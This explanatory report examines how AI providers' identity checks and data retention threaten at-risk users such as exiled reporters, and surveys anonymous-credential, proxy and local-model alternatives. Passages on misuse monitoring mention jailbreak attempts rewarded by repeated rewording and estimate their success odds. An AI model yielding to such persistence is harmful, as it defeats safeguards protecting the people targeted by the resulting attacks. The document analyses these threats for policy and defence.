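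In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, points out that governments can get only data that a company keeps and can link to a user. Deleting old chats therefore helps, but it may come too late, because OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days at a government's request, with a 90-day extension. OpenAI does not promise to tell the user.

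Democratic governments also look for their critics in company records. EFF lists subpoenas that the US Department of Homeland Security has issued since 2025 for data on people who criticized or documented immigration enforcement. The department withdrew many of them after users or companies objected. But PayPal disclosed data on a Minnesota racial justice group within two weeks, and T-Mobile disclosed data on the journalist Georgia Fort and others. These are administrative subpoenas, which no judge approves beforehand. A company can refuse to comply and make the agency go to court, as EFF urges.

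A retired American emailed a government lawyer, asking him to show "common sense and decency" to an Afghan asylum seeker. IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord* reports that within five hours the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed Google for the retiree's IP address and his credit card, driving licence and Social Security numbers, though Google could hand over only those it had.

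EFF's list includes no subpoena to OpenAI or Anthropic. But a passport number is probably non-content data, since it describes the account holder rather than the conversation. If so, American authorities can get it from OpenAI with only a subpoena, but they need a warrant to get the questions a reporter asked.

### Twitter employees who worked for Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a watch that he later valued at $42,000. He then began looking up the accounts of people who criticized the Saudi government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The official later sent him $200,000.

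Abouammo, who worked on media partnerships, used an internal tool called Profile Viewer. It let him look up a user's email address, phone number and IP addresses by username, according to a court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), an American law blog. It is hard to see why he needed this information for his job.

Prosecutors charged a second employee, Ali Alzabarah. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, he left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him about looking up users, and he resigned by email on the way. The World's *Sister of imprisoned Saudi aid worker* (2021) reports that the men allegedly accessed data from more than 6,000 accounts.

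A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other crimes. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, but it left the foreign-agent conviction in place (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

The effect on the users is harder to establish. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh, used an anonymous Twitter account to mock the government's economic policy. Security officers took him from his office in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His family believes the Twitter employees exposed him, but Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) calls how the government found him "a mystery". In March 2026 he was still in custody and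 out of contact with his family, according to PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan*.

Ali Al-Ahmed, a Saudi critic with asylum in the United States, sued Twitter because the two employees had passed on his data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Twitter's motion to dismiss in *Al-Ahmed v. Twitter, Inc.* (2022).

Twitter's logs of these lookups helped prosecutors years later, but by then the Saudi government had the data. Saudi officials still had to work out who was behind an email address or phone number, whereas a passport would have identified the person immediately. An AI provider could reduce the risk by letting very few people open identity records and requiring a second person to approve each lookup.

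### Theft from a contractor

In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, announced that hackers had obtained data from a customer support contractor. The hackers may have seen photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about users' ages.

Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, encrypts identity data in transit and in storage. Anthropic may also look at ID images when it reviews appeals. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but does little against someone who signs in with the password of an employee allowed to see the images.

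Persona has also had a security incident. According to The Next Web, about 2,500 of its files were accessible on a US government-authorized server. It is unclear how sensitive the files were, so the incident is not evidence that anyone's passport leaked. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped the plan after users objected. They distrusted the company because investor Peter Thiel's venture firm backs it, not because of a known misuse of data.

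A stolen passport photograph can help criminals impersonate its owner. The reporter faces another risk if the thieves publish the stolen records, because her ministry can then search them for names without making a legal demand. If it found her name, it would learn that she had used Claude, but not what she had asked.

### New uses for old records

Twitter also let advertisers target users with the phone numbers and email addresses it had asked for to secure their accounts. Users had given accurate information because they thought it would protect them. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty to the US government over this.

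Anthropic promises not to train models on identity data or share it for marketing. On its help page, it also promises to use the data only to confirm who the user is "and not for any other purposes", but further down it adds another purpose, meeting its "legal and safety obligations", which could cover much more. Anthropic might, for example, consider it a safety obligation to compare a new user's face with those of people it has banned.

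Persona may use the data to provide and support "verification and fraud prevention". The help page does not specify whether fraud prevention includes comparing users across Persona's customers. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but the page does not list a retention period. OpenAI's verification instructions do not include a retention period or any promise about reuse.

Storing face measurements adds to the risk because people cannot replace a face as they can a phone number. In the US state of Illinois, people can sue a company that collects such data without proper consent and claim $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under that law. Such payouts may discourage American companies from reusing the data carelessly, but the reporter lives abroad and would probably have trouble relying on the law.

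### South Korea's real-name rule

From 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post. Sites commonly did this with the resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen. People could still post under a nickname, which hid their names from other readers but not from the website. An AI provider that checks passports can likewise learn its users' names, even if other people cannot.

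The rule first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day, and from 2009 to those with more than 100,000. Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply.

According to South Korea's communications regulator, the share of comments that were malicious barely fell, from 13.9% in 2007 to 13.0% a year later. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a larger overall drop in swearing, although it did not hold for every group of users.

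A year-to-year comparison cannot separate the law's effect from that of other changes. The police could also trace many commenters by IP address before 2007, so the rule may have added little to the fear of exposure. Still, people who insult celebrities online often act on impulse and have jobs and reputations to protect, so identity checks should deter them most easily. The small effect therefore weakens the deterrence argument, but it does not test it directly, since people who want help with hacking may weigh the risks differently.

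In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. At the time, people could not replace a registration number as easily as a password.

The real-name law was partly to blame for the theft. It gave large sites a reason to keep asking for identifying data and made it hard for users to refuse. But Korean websites had collected registration numbers before 2007, and many would have continued without the law.

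The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It found no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It also objected that the rule exposed people to data leaks and kept foreigners without a registration number from posting.

### Who has no document to show

The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many were children, and most lived in poorer countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. An AI provider's identity check would turn away far fewer people than that, because many of them have no internet access or are too young for an account. But checking every user would still exclude many people who have done nothing suspicious.

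Among dissidents, the more common problem is probably a document that is no longer valid. Belarus stopped renewing passports at its embassies in 2023, so citizens abroad have to go home for a new one, which opponents of the government cannot safely do. In 2024, Hong Kong cancelled the passports of six activists living in Britain. A cancelled passport may still look valid in a photograph, so its owner could pass a check unless the contractor consults a list of cancelled documents.

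Others have a valid document from a country that OpenAI does not support, such as China, Russia or Iran. Most citizens of those countries live there, so the location rules already exclude them. The document rule adds a burden for those who have left. Nobody has published a count of how many of them want to use a frontier model but have no other ID.

The number of asylum seekers gives a rough idea of how many people might be unable to supply identity records. The United Nations refugee agency reported that about 8.4 million people were waiting for an asylum decision at the end of 2024. Some have valid passports and many will never need a verified AI account, but asylum seekers are the group most likely to have an old passport and temporary papers.

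### An exile with an expired passport and a paper permit

Suppose a journalist has fled to Germany. His passport expired last year, and he is afraid to ask his embassy for another. Germany has given him a paper permit with his photograph on it while it considers his asylum claim. The table shows how the providers' published rules apply to these documents and to two others he might obtain.

| Document | Anthropic | OpenAI |
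|---|---|---|
| Expired passport | No | No |
| Temporary paper permit | No: it refuses temporary paper IDs | Unclear |
| Card from the UN refugee agency | No: not from a government | No: not from a government |
| Refugee travel document from Germany | Probably | Probably |

It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept the paper permit, because the company accepts residence permits but refuses "temporary paper driver's licenses or state-issued IDs". The phrase probably refers to cards from American states, in which case a German permit might pass if it shows his full name, date of birth and a clear portrait. But a reviewer, or software trained mostly on plastic cards, could easily reject it.

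If Germany recognizes him as a refugee, he can get a travel document that works much like a passport. He is most likely to fail the check in the months or years before that decision, when he may be setting up a newsroom in exile and looking for help with translation.

A refugee who fails OpenAI's check keeps ordinary ChatGPT and loses only whatever required the check. If Anthropic has asked for ID because his account looks suspicious, he may lose the account. Neither company's instructions include an alternative for refugees, such as a letter from a lawyer or a press freedom group.

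### Does it help that a contractor holds the images and few users are asked?

Anthropic has responded to worries about identity records by saying that the images stay with Persona. An Anthropic spokesperson also said in June that only a small subset of users has to provide them. Both points matter, but neither addresses every harm.

Keeping the images at Persona does little to protect them from a legal demand. Anthropic controls the data and can view the images, so a court can order it to produce them. Persona is also an American company, and authorities can demand the images from it directly.

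The separation helps more against theft and bribery. Persona stores the passport images and Anthropic stores the conversations, so someone who breaks into one company's systems gets only one of the two. A bribed Anthropic employee with access to both could still connect them, and Anthropic does not say how many employees have that access. A contract that limits what Persona may do with the data does not limit Anthropic, which sets the rules.

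Discord, too, had asked only a small share of its users for ID. It had more than 200 million monthly users, so the 70,000 whose photographs may have leaked were about one in 2,900. Checking fewer people limits how many a breach can expose, but it does not reduce the harm to those whose records leak.

Anthropic does not choose users for identity checks at random. Exiles and foreign correspondents connect through VPNs, move between countries and pay with foreign cards, so they may look like resellers or people evading the location rules. The checks could therefore reach a large fraction of at-risk users even if they reach only a tiny fraction of all users.

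For people without documents, checking only a few users is the better of the two protections. The exile in Germany can use Claude normally until Anthropic asks for ID, which may never happen. But he cannot count on never being asked when choosing a tool for his newsroom, since a single request could cut off his account in the middle of an investigation.

Deleting the images soon after the check would protect users more than giving the images to a contractor, because a court, a thief or a bribed employee can't obtain deleted files. The provider could keep a note that the user had passed. To make a ban last, it would still need some way to recognize the same passport later, and anyone who already had a copy of the passport might be able to use that to find the account.

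The danger an identity record adds also depends on what the provider already knows. If the reporter pays with her own card, her bank can already identify her, so showing a passport mainly adds a photograph and a quicker way to find her name. If she has used Tor, a separate email address and a prepaid account, the passport may be the only thing in the provider's records that identifies her.

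## Can abuse be stopped without knowing the user's name?

To limit or ban a user, a provider has to recognise them when they return, but it doesn't need their name. Since the 1980s cryptographers have worked on ways for a service to check that an anonymous user has permission to use it, count their requests and block them. These methods work fairly well for limits and bans. They help much less against misuse that becomes apparent only across many requests, and they cannot protect users whose own writing reveals who they are.

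### A signature on something the signer never saw

In 1982 the American cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures as a basis for untraceable electronic money. He compared the method to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. A voter seals a ballot inside, an official signs the outside, and the carbon paper transfers the signature onto the ballot. The official can later recognise the signature without ever having seen the ballot.

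A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A blind signature works like this:

1. The user's device makes up a long random number, the token, and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of it.
2. The device disguises the hash by multiplying it by a number derived from a random "blinding factor".
3. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token, for instance because she has paid. It signs the disguised number and returns the result.
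4. The device removes the blinding factor, which leaves a valid signature on the original hash.
5. Later, perhaps through Tor, the user presents the token and its signature. The service checks the signature and refuses any token it has seen before.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key is *N* = 55 and *e* = 3, and the issuer's secret key is *d* = 27. Every result is a remainder after division by 55, written "mod 55". The keys are chosen so that raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 27 gives back the original number.

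Suppose the token's hash is 7 and the user picks 3 as the blinding factor.

- The user sends 7 × 3³ = 189, which is 24 mod 55.
- The issuer signs it by computing 24²⁷ mod 55 = 29, and returns 29.
- The user divides by 3. In arithmetic mod 55 this means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 29 × 37 = 1,073, or 28 mod 55.
- Anyone can check the signature by computing 28³ = 21,952, which is 7 mod 55.

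The issuer saw only 24 and 29. When the user later presents 7 and 28, the issuer can confirm that it signed the token but cannot tell for whom. Another user with a token hash of 2 and a blinding factor of 23 would also have sent 24, because 2 × 23³ is 24 mod 55. The issuer therefore cannot infer the hash from 24.

The hash prevents forgery because a forger would also need a token whose hash is 7. Without it, anyone could pick 28, cube it and claim to hold a signature on 7. Real keys have more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out the secret key or find such a token by searching.

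The mathematics alone does not guarantee the reporter's anonymity. If the issuer gave her a public key that nobody else had, her signatures would identify her, so users need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. If she bought a token at 9:00 and spent it at 9:01, the timing could also identify her.

### Tokens that limit use

Cloudflare adopted Privacy Pass in 2017, partly to spare Tor users from repeated CAPTCHAs. A visitor solves one puzzle, receives a batch of tokens and uses one at each later site instead of solving another puzzle. The first version used a close relative of blind signatures, and only the issuer could check the tokens. The 2024 internet standard also allows RSA blind signatures.

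An AI provider could sell tokens in the same way. Each token would pay for one answer, and a newsroom might buy 1,000 and hand them to its reporters. The provider would know that it had sold the newsroom 1,000 answers, but it could not tell from the tokens which questions came from the newsroom.

Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, warn that Privacy Pass is vulnerable to timing attacks if the issuer and the website work together. An AI company that sold its own tokens would be both the issuer and the website. A newsroom should therefore buy its tokens well before it needs them, when many other customers are also buying.

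Prepaid tokens limit what a user can do for a given price, but a rich abuser can buy more. Another method gives every registered person the same allowance. For each request the user's device computes

*h* = PRF(*t*, *cnt* ‖ *usk*)

Here *usk* is the user's secret key, *t* is the current day, and *cnt* is a counter for the day's requests. PRF is a pseudorandom function, which turns these inputs into a number that looks random. If the limit is 20 requests a day, the device can produce 20 acceptable values of *h*. With each request, it sends one of these values and a zero-knowledge proof that a registered user computed it within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else to the provider. A twenty-first request would have to repeat an earlier value, and the provider refuses repeats. The next day the user gets 20 new values that nobody can connect with the old ones.

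Checking these proofs takes time, which is a problem for a website facing a flood of requests. Akama and colleagues therefore replace the proof with an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to hide its work even from the computer's owner. The user encrypts her credential, the period and the counter so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave checks them and passes the website a one-time number. One processor core can handle about 13,900 requests a second, and each check takes a few hundred microseconds, about 28 times faster than two earlier schemes.

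AI providers would gain little from that speed, because by this comparison the slower schemes need roughly ten milliseconds per request, while a frontier model may need many seconds to write an answer. The enclave also adds a weakness, because it runs on the service's own machines. Akama and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, but *πCreds* warns that someone with physical access can extract the key that proves an enclave is genuine. A user who distrusts the provider is probably better off with the slower proofs, which do not depend on the provider's hardware.

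### Bans without names

A rate limit lets an abuser start again in each new period. Using the simplified jailbreak figures from earlier, someone with three attempts has about a 23% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If a limit allows three attempts a month, he has 36 in a year, and his chance rises to 1 − 0.915³⁶, or about 96%. A permanent ban after the third attempt would keep it at about 23%, if he could not get a second credential.

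Nymble, a system proposed in 2007, was designed to let sites such as Wikipedia ban an abusive Tor user without banning Tor. One organization sees the user's IP address and gives her a pseudonym. A second sees only the pseudonym and gives her a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day. A website cannot tell that two tickets belong to the same person.

If someone vandalises a page, the website sends the ticket back with a complaint. The second organization releases a number that the website uses to compute and refuse the vandal's remaining tickets for that day. The number comes from a chain of one-way calculations, so the website can't easily compute earlier tickets from it, and whatever the vandal did before the complaint stays unlinkable. The ban ends when the next series of tickets begins.

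Nymble keeps users anonymous only if the two organizations don't cooperate. Akama and colleagues point out that if the two organizations collude with the website, they can identify every user. A government with power over both could force them to.

A newer design, zk-promises (2024), removes the need to trust such organizations. The user's device keeps a record of her standing, such as the number of strikes against her. With each request, she gives the provider a ticket that it can use later to add a strike. Before her next request, she has to prove in zero knowledge that her record includes every strike issued so far and that the total is below the limit for a ban. The provider never learns which earlier requests were hers.

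Being able to ban a user after a delay matters for AI because providers often discover misuse long after they have answered. But such a ban doesn't show what else the person did. After Anthropic found the Chinese espionage campaign, it spent ten days tracing its extent. If requests had been fully unlinkable, Anthropic could have banned whoever sent the request that gave the hackers away, but it would have had trouble working out which other requests were theirs and which organizations they had attacked.

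### One credential for each person

Banning an anonymous user fails if that person can register again. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to prevent this. An issuer gives each real person only one credential, which the person can use under a different pseudonym on each website. Neither the issuer nor the websites can connect those pseudonyms, even if they share their records.

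The pseudonym stays the same at any one website, so an AI provider could link a user's requests, notice a harmful project and ban the pseudonym permanently. The banned user could not return with a new credential from the same issuer. The fraud rings that copied Claude through about 24,000 accounts would have needed a different person's credential for each one.

People already sell access to verified AI accounts, and personhood credentials would be worth selling too, so an abuser might buy several. A per-person limit also weakens if the provider accepts several issuers, because someone could get one credential from each. For a reporter, a lasting pseudonym brings back the risk that one slip will link her name to everything she has asked under it.

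### Who issues the first credential

To give each person only one credential, an issuer has to recognise people who come back for a second. It might use passports, face or iris scans, or in-person meetings. Akama and colleagues assume a reliable identity check at registration, so users would still have to identify themselves at that stage.

A blind credential reduces the risk that someone will link a user's name to their requests, but doesn't eliminate it. When Persona holds a passport image and Anthropic holds the conversations, someone with access to both can match them. With a blind credential, the issuer has a list of names and the provider has a set of requests, but no record connects them. A thief or a court that obtained both would have to match them by timing or by the content of the requests.

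A list of credential holders can be dangerous. If few people except dissidents wanted anonymous access to AI, a ministry could learn a lot from the names alone. A credential that millions of people hold for an ordinary purpose, such as proving their age, would be much safer. A repressive state would also be a poor issuer, because it could refuse credentials to its critics and create extra ones for its police. And an exile with an expired passport could fail an issuer's check just as he fails the providers' checks now.

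*πCreds* avoids relying on a single issuer by deriving credentials from accounts that a person already has. But a bank account is good evidence of a real person partly because the bank has already checked a passport. Such evidence can also be manipulated. In a test with Amazon purchase records, spending a modest amount noticeably raised the score on a credential meant to show expertise in a product.

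A press freedom group could vouch for people it knows, as discussed earlier, or the provider could require a deposit. Suppose a user puts down $50 in anonymous digital cash and loses it if the provider bans her. Ten bans would cost a criminal $500, the same as the ten borrowed identities in the earlier example, and nobody would have to show a passport. However, $50 is a lot of money for many activists, and a provider that kept the deposits would profit from banning people by mistake.

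### Hiding the sender behind a proxy

The Open Anonymity Project tries to give people anonymous access to frontier models without waiting for providers to change their systems. Its founders call the approach "unlinkable inference". Inference means running a model to get an answer, and the approach aims to stop the provider from linking that answer to a person.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes how services like this work. The user buys credit, anonymously if she wishes, and sends her prompt through a proxy, which strips out her IP address and other identifying data before passing the prompt to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Open Anonymity also has a scrubber that uses an AI model to replace names with labels and remove writing habits such as emoji, odd capitals and catchphrases.

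The scrubber gives the same name the same label each time. If the reporter's memo mentions an official on page 12 and again on page 340, the provider's model can still link the two mentions. But the scrubber leaves the rest of the memo's wording unchanged, and the ministry has its own copy to compare it with.

The user has to trust the proxy, because she has no proof that it does not keep or sell her prompts. The proxy also needs a way to deal with abuse. If one customer asks for help with an attack, the provider may cut off the proxy, and every other customer would lose access through it, much as one abuser can get a Tor exit relay's address blocked for everyone. A proxy could use anonymous bans to remove the abuser without learning who he is.

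The largest gap is that the provider still reads the text. Some services encrypt the prompt so that the company running the model cannot read it, but these services work only with certain models.

### How much the text gives away

Pham and colleagues tested whether a provider could recognise a person from the text alone. They used two sets of real conversations:

- WildChat, with 172,509 conversations between OpenAI models and about 25,000 users. The typical conversation contains only 45 words from the user.
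- SWE-Chat, with 3,989 conversations between 146 software developers and coding tools, mainly Claude Code. The typical conversation contains 58 words from the developer.

The compilers of the two sets had already removed the personal information they detected. Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding conversations.

The researchers then imagined that everyone had switched to an anonymous proxy at the same moment. They treated the first three quarters of the conversations as the provider's old records, with each author known, and the last quarter as anonymous. The attack turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists. In the simplest version, the attacker found the old conversation closest to each anonymous one and guessed that the same person had written both.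 If even the closest was too different, the attacker concluded that the author was someone not in the old records.

Pham and colleagues counted a user as identified if the attack correctly matched at least one of her conversations to her. They counted a false acceptance if it matched at least one of a stranger's conversations to somebody in the old records. With false acceptances held to 10% of strangers, the attack identified about 50 to 75% of the coding users and up to 10% of the chat users. Random guessing identified no more than 5% of the coding users and 1% of the chat users.

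The coding result comes from only about 30 people, using old records that ran up to the switch. The attack identified fewer people when the records were older. Many developers had probably continued the same project after the switch, so the attack may have matched projects rather than people. The chat result is more reliable because there were roughly 500 to 1,500 people to identify. It may understate the risk, because Pham and colleagues told chat users apart by IP address and browser details, which sometimes counted one person as several.

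A provider could not rely on these matches to name users or to decide whom to ban. Suppose a proxy has 1,000 users, of whom 200 once had named accounts with the provider. At the rates for chat, the attack would correctly identify 20 of those 200 and wrongly match 80 of the 800 who never had named accounts. At most one match in five would be right, since the attack can also confuse one former customer with another. A ministry with other clues might still find a list of 100 names very useful, and the 80 people wrongly named could suffer for it.

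Pham and colleagues tested three ways of rewriting prompts, and none substantially reduced the share of users identified. The first was a tool that pushed every prompt towards the same formal style, and the second was Open Anonymity's scrubber. The third, which they designed themselves, added text meant to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else. One likely reason for the poor results is that a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify a user, so a defence has to work on every conversation. Another is that the tools mostly change the style and leave the subject unchanged.

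The attack requires earlier conversations under the user's name. A reporter who starts a sensitive investigation in her own account and moves to a proxy halfway through is in the worst position. She is much safer if she works on that story only through the proxy. The provider may still be able to group her anonymous conversations. In a separate test without names, Pham and colleagues sorted conversations by author far better than chance, though with many mistakes. One conversation that named her newspaper could then expose the rest of the group.

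### Why Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days

Tokens and anonymous bans work on requests the provider already recognises as harmful, but it often cannot recognise harm from a single request. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security student might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

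Detecting such a pattern requires keeping the first conversation until the second one arrives. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, which prevents this. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, including when customers reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One aim is to catch attackers who reword a refused request hundreds of times, hoping that one version will work.

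By default, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes a conversation after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

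The rule changed nothing for people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations. Anthropic expected businesses to dislike the rule, and many declined to use Claude Fable 5. The company accepted that loss, which suggests it really considered the data important for security.

### Leaving the text with the customer

On August 19 OpenAI announced another way to look for patterns, called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems examine related conversations while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can show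 OpenAI the conversation, for instance to appeal.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consulting firm Convective, summarises OpenAI's technical guide. When a classifier flags a conversation for review, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the text and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records but no copy. Convective reports that OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22.

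Anthropic soon moved in the same direction, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, which lets businesses keep the monitored text in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and alert the customer's staff, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23 business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

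| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or a cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
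| Who reviews flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider learns | It can open the flagged text | Not fully explained; alerts go to the customer | Type of activity and severity |

The two companies now disagree much less than they did in August. Both have concluded that someone has to keep the text for a while, but not necessarily the provider. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes an analyst who made the underlying point that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

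### What nobody has shown yet

Both companies emphasise that their staff cannot read the customer's text, but their software still has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this distinction and notes that, before either system reached customers, neither company had explained how its software reads text that the company says it cannot see. Neither had by then published an independent audit or the criteria for flagging a conversation.

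OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation now refers readers to an appendix of that paper, so the paper exists. But a company's description of its design cannot prove that the software it runs matches. Outside experts would have to check that, and check again after updates. *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems of such systems. Tetali, who wrote it, leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure.

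It is also unclear how well the systems work, because neither announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Spotting a pattern within one company's stored conversations is probably easier than spotting one across many customers. The groups that copied Claude spread their requests over thousands of accounts, each of which looked ordinary. If each customer's text is stored separately under its own keys, the software needs some way to compare customers, and neither announcement describes one.

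Promises not to retain data have exceptions too. Under its documentation, OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged conversations. Under a different arrangement, OpenAI can keep the text encrypted on its own servers, where human reviewers can't read it "unless required by applicable law". Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with a zero-retention agreement, so some record of a suspicious request remains after the text is gone.

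### Why a bank gets this and a dissident does not

OpenAI's system is for approved businesses and developers. Axios reports that it does not cover people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic also requires organizations to apply for its version, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying does not guarantee access.

Money is part of the explanation. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the design and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Banks and hospitals are legally required to protect their data and can refuse to buy a product that does not let them do so, while dissidents have no comparable influence.

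Another reason is technical: these systems send an alert to the customer and rely on the customer's staff to investigate. This makes sense at a bank, where the suspect may be a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. But when the customer is one person working alone, the alert goes to the suspect, who also holds the evidence and can delete it. OpenAI could still ban her, because it receives the category and severity of each alert, but only she could check whether the alert was right.

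The bank also gives up anonymity, which the reporter needs, by signing a contract in its own name and taking responsibility for its users. A reporter behind a proxy stays anonymous but doesn't get the confidentiality that the bank does.

A newsroom or human rights group that vouches for its members could give them some of both by applying as the customer, keeping the encrypted records and investigating alerts. The basic design doesn't require the customer to be the user's employer, so a press freedom group abroad could in principle do the same for freelancers. It would need technical staff and money for storage, and its records would be an obvious target for hackers and police.

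### Linking requests finds abuse and people

Pham and colleagues tested an attack that groups conversations by their likely author, much as a safety team does. A method that is better at linking the pieces of a hacker's split-up project will usually also be better at linking a reporter's separate personas.

A provider could link a user's requests for a limited time, rather than always or never. A user might have one pseudonym for a day or a month and then receive a new one that nobody can connect with the old one. Strikes for abuse could carry over anonymously, so that a ban would still hold.

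| How long requests stay linkable | Misuse the provider could notice | What one slip by the reporter exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | A request that is harmful by itself | One request |
| One day | Hundreds of rewordings of a refused request | A day's work |
| 30 days | A hacking campaign that lasts several weeks | A month's work |
| As long as the account exists | Slow projects spread over many months | Everything she has asked |

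The last column shows the best case. If the reporter keeps working on the same ministry documents, someone who has the text of her conversations may be able to link one month's pseudonym to the next by subject alone. Short periods protect her well only if the provider also deletes the text soon or never holds it.

How long a provider should link a user's requests depends on what the user is asking for. Linking cannot stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, but hacking campaigns take many requests, so a provider has good reason to link requests for security work over weeks or longer. It has little reason to link document translation requests for more than a day.

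## Are the alternatives to verified access good enough?

A reporter who will not show a passport can still run an open-weight model on her own computer, use one on a sealed server, or buy access to a closed model from an unofficial reseller. The first two are probably good enough for much of her work, though not for the hardest security tasks. The reseller is a bad choice for anyone who needs to keep information secret.

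### A model on her own computer

Free apps such as Ollama and LM Studio download a model and then run it without an internet connection. The user's ISP can see the download but none of her questions. The apps don't require an account, so nobody can ban her or ask for identification.

The main difficulty is the size of the models. A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and a computer normally has to hold all of them in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ranks first in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a list by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes (GB) even when compressed to half a byte each, while a good laptop has 32 GB of memory.

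In November 2025 a developer ran an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on two Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each (Willison, 2025). The desktops cost about $9,500 each at the time and together generated about 11 words a second. At that speed, translating 400 pages would take about five hours.

A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold a compressed model of about 35 billion parameters. The leading small models are Qwen4 35B A3B, from China's Alibaba, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. A middle option for a newsroom with a few thousand dollars is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters and should fit on a machine with 128 GB, though compression may make it less accurate.

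### A sealed server

Maple AI and Tinfoil run larger open-weight models for their users inside secure enclaves, the sealed hardware described earlier. Before the reporter sends anything, her app should check that it has reached a genuine enclave running the promised software. This check, called remote attestation, generally works as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside it.
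2. The chip signs this hash and the enclave's public key with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The app checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of the code the company has published.
4. If they match, the app encrypts her question so that only the software in the enclave can read it.

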